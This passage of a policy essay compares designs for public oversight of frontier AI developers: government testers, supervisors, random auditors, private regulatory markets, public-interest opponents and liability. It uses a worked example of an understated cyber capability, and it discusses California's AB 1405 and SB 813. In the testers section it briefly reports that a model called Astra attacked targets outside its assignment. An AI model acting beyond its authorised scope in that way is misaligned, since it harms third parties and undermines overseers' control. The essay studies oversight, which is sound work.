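Having industry pay for shared test tools, but not for the work of defining a pass, puts its money where it can least affect the outcome. A company gains little from funding a common test environment if it cannot decide the passing score. The tools can still have some influence, because people tend to measure what the available tools measure. Those who write the definitions will also still need developers to explain how their models work, so neutral funding would remove one source of influence but leave the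 developers' information advantage in place.

Funding is also of little use if an evaluation body cannot see the models. Developers currently grant access at their own discretion, under confidentiality agreements and one release at a time. Even a body with a fully independent board could examine only what a developer chose to show it, as is the case for Transluce at OpenAI. The three writers add that people who can test frontier models well increasingly work for private companies. An independent body would have to match industry pay or depend on staff who expect to return to a developer, like the patent examiners who favoured their future employers.

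FINRA has never faced some of the other problems. An evaluation that shows how a model could break into a power grid is itself dangerous, and a body with early access to every frontier model would be an obvious target for foreign spies. It would have to classify enough of its findings to avoid helping attackers while publishing enough for the public to judge its work. Foreign governments may also hesitate to accept standards from a body that American companies fund. Citizens may trust it less if it examines cyberattacks and weapons but ignores jobs and privacy.

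A more basic weakness is that no one yet has a settled way to measure how dangerous an AI model is, whereas a broker's records can show whether it took a client's money. Tests become too easy, results are uncertain, and a certificate may be out of date after the next update to the model. A standards body that wrote today's tests into its rules could certify a developer on the basis of a test that the developer's own staff no longer trusted. To avoid this, the body would have to revise its tests often, and developers would usually be the first to know which ones no longer worked.

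## Public oversight designs and the information gap each one closes

A developer can narrow or end an arrangement it entered voluntarily. Governments and researchers have proposed six kinds of public oversight that depend less on the developer's goodwill. The six kinds differ in what an outsider would learn and how soon.

To compare these designs, suppose a developer starts using a new model internally in February. In an early test, the model breaks into a well-defended network without help in 2 of 40 attempts, and staff blame a flaw in the test setup. In May they repeat the test ten times, and the model fails every time. The system card released with the model on 1 June reports that the capability is absent. If the model really succeeds in 5% of attempts, it will fail ten times in a row about 60% of the time. The system card would then be wrong even though nobody had lied, and the only evidence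 against it would be in the developer's files.

### Government testers

A public testing body gets access to a model and runs its own tests. UK AISI had more than 100 technical staff in 2025, but it has no legal power to demand access to a model. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology and also relies on agreements with developers. The EU's AI Office can legally demand access, but it was still building its test environments in autumn 2026.

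In the example, a testing body with access in mid-May could make 100 attempts. If the attempts were independent, it would have a 99% chance of seeing at least one success and so learning before release that the system card was wrong. It would not learn about the February test, because it would have access to the model but not to the developer's files. It would also need enough time, which UK AISI lacked for some of its tests of Astra.

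A body that depends on voluntary access has a reason to stay on good terms with developers, since a developer could respond to a harsh report by withholding its next model. Governments can also give the body conflicting tasks. When the US Commerce Department gave CAISI its current name in June 2025, it asked the centre to be industry's main contact in government for testing and to help guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. Officials with both tasks may find it awkward to publish a result that a foreign regulator could use.

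Government testers can find problems, as UK AISI did when Astra attacked targets outside its assignment. There is much less evidence that their findings change what developers do, because developers still decide whether to release their models.

### Supervisors who can demand records

Supervisors fill the gap that testers leave, because they can ask for the developer's records. *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, a paper from GovAI, describes supervision as combining powers to gather information with wide discretion over how to use those powers. It acknowledges that supervisors can have a lot of power and little oversight, so it recommends supervision only where no other kind of regulation can achieve the goal, the goal matters more than the risks of giving officials discretion, and supervision could work. It concludes that supervision of frontier AI developers meets these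 conditions.

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that the law should cover companies instead of individual models. It could apply, for example, to any company that spends more than a certain amount a year on AI research or computing power. Rules that cover only models trained with more than a set amount of computing power can miss dangerous models. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024, outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below the threshold in SB 1047. Developers also have a reason to keep a model just under any such threshold. A regulator overseeing the whole company could ask about matters that no test of a model reveals, such as how the company guards against sabotage by its staff.

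In March, a supervisor could ask the developer in the example for a dated list of every cyber test on models in internal use. The developer would have to include the two successes, so the supervisor would learn of them almost three months before release. A standing order for such lists would be better than occasional requests, because the supervisor would not need to suspect anything first.

Discretion lets a supervisor pursue an odd result, but it also lets the supervisor ignore one without outsiders noticing. State supervisors were more lenient than federal ones with the same banks, and researchers could show this only because the two took turns examining them. Having two agencies take turns examining an AI developer could expose leniency in the same way, although the developer might reasonably object to answering the same questions twice. In Gujarat, on the other hand, the regulator's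 own judgment about which plants to inspect seems to have been more useful than random selection.

### Auditors the developer does not choose

A public body could keep a list of qualified auditors, assign them to developers at random and pay them from a fund to which all developers contribute. This would stop developers from picking the most lenient auditor.

In the example, an assigned auditor could repeat the May test, and 60 attempts would give it about a 95% chance of seeing the model succeed at least once. If it could also read the test logs, it would find the February result and could ask why the staff had dismissed it. An audit that had to finish before release would find the problem by the end of May, but one due each December would find it six months too late.

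This design moves the risk of capture to whoever writes the list and sets the fees. Established developers could lobby for qualifications that only evaluators they already know can meet, or for a fee too low to cover thorough work.

The trial in Gujarat is stronger evidence than any of the other designs has. Auditors there filed far fewer false reports when they were assigned to firms, paid from a central fund and subject to repeat checks. But they measured pollution against fixed limits, and nobody has tested the arrangement on AI.

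### Private regulators with a public licence

In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) propose that governments require AI companies to buy oversight from private regulators. A government would set the outcomes it wants, license regulators that can achieve them, and audit those regulators. Companies would choose among the licensed regulators. Private regulators could invest in new technical methods that Hadfield and Clark think governments are unlikely to develop, such as software that continuously samples a company's transactions.

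Their proposal tries to solve two problems at once. Legislators struggle to turn broad goals into technical requirements, but if they leave this to industry, private companies end up making choices about values that belong to the public. Under regulatory markets, the public would choose the goals and private specialists would work out how to meet them. Hadfield and Clark accept that this won't suit every case. Their examples of measurable outcomes include the rate of fraudulent transactions and accidents involving self-driving cars. A government can count those, but it cannot judge a regulator of frontier AI by the number of catastrophes if there have been none. (Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which would be one of the companies under supervision.)

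Ball (2025) proposes a voluntary system in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. A developer that met a private body's heightened standard of care would be protected from tort liability (the duty to compensate people it has wrongly harmed) when customers misuse its models. Government would authorise and oversee several competing bodies. Ball includes safeguards against a race to the bottom and argues that experimenting with several approaches is better than relying on one central regulator. But a developer will join only if the protection is worth more to it than the cost of meeting the standard. Ball has cited FINRA as a successful private standard-setter. A forum post, *Liability for Misuse of Models*, replies that FINRA has close to a monopoly, so its record is little evidence of how competing regulators would behave.

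Weil (2026) argues in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* that competition would push private regulators towards leniency, as it did with credit-rating agencies before the 2008 crisis. The government could withdraw a lenient regulator's licence, but it would need the expertise to challenge the regulator's technical judgments. Private regulators were meant to make up for the government's lack of that expertise.

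### How to pay a private regulator

Governments could also pay private regulators in ways that reward careful work. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses game theory to compare two such schemes. A "bounty" pays a regulator only when it catches an unsafe company. A "vigilant" payment goes to all regulators except those the government finds to have missed unsafe behaviour they should have detected.

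In a simplified version, careful checking costs a regulator $1 million per developer, and developers behave safely only when they can see that the checks are careful. The government offers $3 million. Under the bounty scheme, a careful regulator deters its developer from unsafe behaviour, so it catches nobody, earns no bounty and loses the $1 million it spent on checking. A lazy regulator spends nothing, so regulators become lazy and developers become unsafe.

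Under the vigilant scheme, the careful regulator keeps $2 million. A lazy one gets $3 million unless the government discovers what it missed. If the government discovers a share d of such failures, the lazy regulator expects 3(1 − d), so careful work pays only if 2 is greater than 3(1 − d), or d is greater than one-third. In general, the condition is

d > c / g,

where c is the cost of careful checking and g is the government's payment.

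A larger payment lets the government keep regulators careful even if it finds fewer failures. But Bova and colleagues warn that generous payments can lead regulators to over-regulate, slowing down companies whose systems carry little risk. They also stress that the government has to keep watching the market itself. This is difficult in AI, where a missed capability may cause no visible harm for years.

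Their results come from simulations with 50 regulators and 50 AI companies, many more of each than exist at the frontier. The case for regulatory markets in AI is therefore almost entirely theoretical. In the February example, a licensed regulator with constant access to test logs could see the two successes within days, but nobody knows whether a regulator that needed the developer's business would challenge the developer over them.

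### California's voluntary version

California adopted a weaker form of this idea on 9 September 2026, when Governor Newsom signed AB 1405 and SB 813. From 2029, AB 1405 allows only registered auditors to audit the controls that companies need to comply with state law. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, these auditors may not evaluate their own earlier work or have interests that would compromise their objectivity. They must report the audit's limitations and whether the company followed its internal safety standards.

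SB 813 adds a voluntary higher tier of auditors, called independent verification organizations (IVOs). They must show the state's Government Operations Agency that they can assess AI risks and identify suitable methods. They must also report each year on their methods and on any funding that could affect their independence.

Neither law requires a developer to have an audit. A developer can therefore still assess itself, even though Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, said that industry could not be expected to "grade its own homework", as CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reported. If a developer orders an audit, the auditor must give the report to the company, and the state publishes information about the auditor on its website. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), a record of the bill's versions, lists no general duty to publish the findings.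 In the example, the audit might reveal the February result to executives who had not heard of it but leave the public with the same system card.

Newsom went further in an executive order on 18 September. He brought some deadlines forward to 2027 and asked for recommendations by 16 November on placing IVOs inside frontier developers and having them verify safety frameworks. He also asked whether developers should have to report losses of control over a model. These changes would give outsiders much more information than the two laws do.

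### What changed before the signing

Earlier drafts of SB 813 gave developers more legal protection than the signed law does. A March 2025 version offered civil immunity for harm caused by a privately certified model, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). Another draft, in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have made courts presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person showed otherwise. Under the signed law, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit. Legislators removed the legal protection most likely to attract developers, which counts against the idea that industry simply got its way.

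Other changes weakened the system. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, one draft required a state commission to write a minimum compliance standard and an advanced safety standard. The signed law instead has the agency run working groups that ask interested parties to help identify standards. Developers will be able to send more experts to those meetings than most campaign groups can, and it may be hard to tell afterwards whose suggestions officials adopted.

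An earlier version of AB 1405 barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The official summary of the signed law mentions only a ban on seeking or accepting such a job during the audit. This looks like a change for the worse, because American patent examiners favoured their future employers, though a long ban could discourage good people from becoming auditors.

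Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that OpenAI supported both laws, while the Business Software Alliance (BSA), a trade association, warned that California would add to a patchwork of inconsistent standards. BSA also objected that SB 813 set few objective minimum qualifications for IVOs. This criticism serves its members' interests, but BSA is right that an agency with vague criteria can approve a weak auditor.

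OpenAI may also have liked a law that requires no audit, gives audits some weight in court, and lets companies reuse suitable assessments they have already paid for, whatever it learned from the Hugging Face attack. A small competitor without an audit could look careless by comparison. Mondaq already advises investors to ask questions when a company has no audit record, so a voluntary system can put some pressure on newcomers without a legal barrier.

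### Opponents with access

In 1991, Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed fighting capture by including a public-interest group in a regulator's dealings with a company. The group would see everything the regulator sees, take part in negotiations, and have the same right as the regulator to sue the company. A regulator that made a secret deal would then have to hide it from a well-informed opponent. In theory, a competing source of information helps most when its bias is moderate and it knows what the company knows.

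Public funding would let such a group hire people who can understand a system card, but a government that disliked the group's criticism could cut the money. Relying on a developer's donations would be worse. Ayres and Braithwaite wanted groups to compete for the position, so that the public could replace one that had become too friendly with industry. In AI, the group would also need security clearance, because some test results could help an attacker.

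In the example, access to the regulator's files would not help if the regulator had never received the February result. A published list of tests would help more, since anyone could see that a test took place in February and ask why the system card left it out. An employee could reveal the result at any time, but SB 53 protects only certain employees who report serious dangers, and a researcher who is worried by a 5% success rate may not be sure that the law covers reporting it. AB 1405 bars registered auditors from retaliating against their own whistleblowers, which helps if an audit firm tries to hide a finding.

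Much of the evidence for this design comes from individual cases. The FDA statistician's objections to Aduhelm showed that an opponent can make a disputed decision visible without being able to prevent it.

### Making developers pay for harm

Liability requires the least advance knowledge from a regulator, because a government doesn't have to know which safeguards work if developers expect to pay for the harm their models cause. Liability appeals to people who disagree about much else. Judge Glock (Judge is his first name), research director of the conservative Manhattan Institute, wants companies to pay for actual harm instead of trying to satisfy a regulator. He argues in Townhall's *Here’s What a Conservative Approach to AI Regulation Could Look Like* (2026) that existing tort law can make them pay without a new bureaucracy.

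Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission from 2021 to 2025, also wants officials to use existing laws on defective products, negligence and deceptive business practices, and to hold executives personally responsible. Unlike Glock, she wants mandatory testing and independent supervision as well. She distrusts self-regulation partly because of Meta, which began its own oversight initiatives around 2018. By her account, jury trials almost a decade later revealed that it had concealed evidence of harm to children and teenagers. If she is right, the courts uncovered what the company knew only after many of the children would have grown up.

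The example shows the same delay. If someone used the model to attack a hospital in September, the hospital could sue, and its lawyers could demand the developer's test records. The lawyers would probably not find the February result, or the messages in which staff explained it away, until a year or more after release. If the attack failed or nobody attempted one, they would find nothing. Glock accepts a version of this limit, acknowledging that there is no tort case without actual damages, even after an incident like the Hugging Face attack.

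Liability also depends on information that developers are best placed to have. Under current law, the injured person generally has to prove that the developer failed to take a well-established precaution that would have prevented the harm, according to Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*. In a new field, few precautions are well established, and the developer knows the most about them. Holding developers liable whether or not they were careless would avoid this problem, but it could also make them restrict useful answers. FIRE's *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?* raises this concern and reports that one tracker already counts nearly 100 liability cases against AI developers.

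The largest harms create a different problem, because a company cannot pay more than it owns. Suppose a developer worth $500 billion runs a 1% risk of causing $5 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $50 billion, but the company can lose at most $500 billion, so its own expected loss is $5 billion. It would save money by not buying a $10 billion safeguard that would eliminate the risk.

Weil would require developers to carry liability insurance, so that an insurer loses money if it misjudges the risk. He points out that fire insurers backed the laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories, which tests electrical products. An insurer could inspect the example's developer before agreeing to cover it, and charge more if the company refused to show its test logs. Weil concedes that insurers cannot cover the most extreme catastrophes. For these he suggests public backstops, or making every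 frontier developer pay part of the bill when one of them causes a disaster. The second idea, which Lawfare has also published as "shared residual liability", would give each company a reason to watch its rivals.

Ramakrishnan (2026), in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, calls liability after the fact inadequate on its own and in some respects perverse, because society relies so heavily on developers to discover the risks. A company that investigates a danger produces records that a plaintiff can use against it, so it may prefer not to investigate. He therefore wants government institutions or neutral experts to make sure developers investigate properly. Marcus (2026), in *Liability, regulation, and AI’s new false dichotomy*, also supports liability but objects to using it as an argument against regulation.

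Fines for false statements can apply before anyone is hurt. Suppose hiding a bad test result is worth $50 million to a developer, and the developer has a 10% chance of being caught. The fine must exceed $500 million to remove the incentive. SB 53's maximum fine is far below that, while the EU's could be high enough for a very large company. But neither fine would necessarily apply to the February result, because the staff sincerely believed it was a mistake.

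Developers could capture liability law by lobbying for immunity like that offered in the first drafts of SB 813. They could also settle cases privately, which would compensate the victim but keep the test records secret.

### Combinations that cover each other's gaps

| Design | What an outsider would learn in the example | Earliest likely date | How developers could weaken it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
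| Government testers | The model sometimes succeeds | Mid-May, with access | Withhold access or time | Good on finding problems, thin on changing decisions |
| Supervisors | The February result | March | Win over officials whose leniency is hard to see | Mixed, from banking and pollution control |
| Assigned auditors | The model sometimes succeeds; the February result if they see the logs | Late May, or December under a yearly audit | Influence the list of auditors and their fees | Strong trial, but on pollution |
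| Licensed private regulators | The February result, if the licence gives access to logs | February | Choose the most lenient | Mostly theory |
| Funded opponents and whistleblowers | The February result, if an insider speaks or the list of tests is public | February | Restrict funding, access or legal protection | Theory and individual cases |
| Liability | The February result and the staff's reasons for dismissing it | A year or more after release | Obtain immunity or settle privately | Long use elsewhere, little on extreme harm |

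Supervisors and government testers would work well together. The February result would give testers a reason to make 100 attempts instead of ten, and the supervisor could order the developer to give them enough time. If the testers found a success first, the supervisor could search the company's files for earlier ones.

Assigned auditors could handle routine checks, but they need a regulator that acts on bad results, as the Gujarat trial suggested. Tips from whistleblowers can help auditors and regulators decide where to look, provided whistleblowers can report to someone with the power to demand records.

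Liability works better alongside a duty to test, because developers can't then protect themselves by not looking for dangers. Compulsory insurance would give insurers a financial reason to inspect developers. Giving certified developers immunity from lawsuits widens the information gap, because if the certifier is lenient, victims also lose the chance to uncover what the developer knew.

Running several designs at once requires money and, more importantly, skilled people. The agency that will run California's auditor registry expected an earlier version of AB 1405 to cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). That estimate covered registering auditors but not testing models. Testing bodies, supervisors, auditors and insurers would compete with developers for the same small group of specialists. If a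 government spread those specialists across six weak bodies, it might have nobody who could recognise why two successes in 40 attempts mattered.
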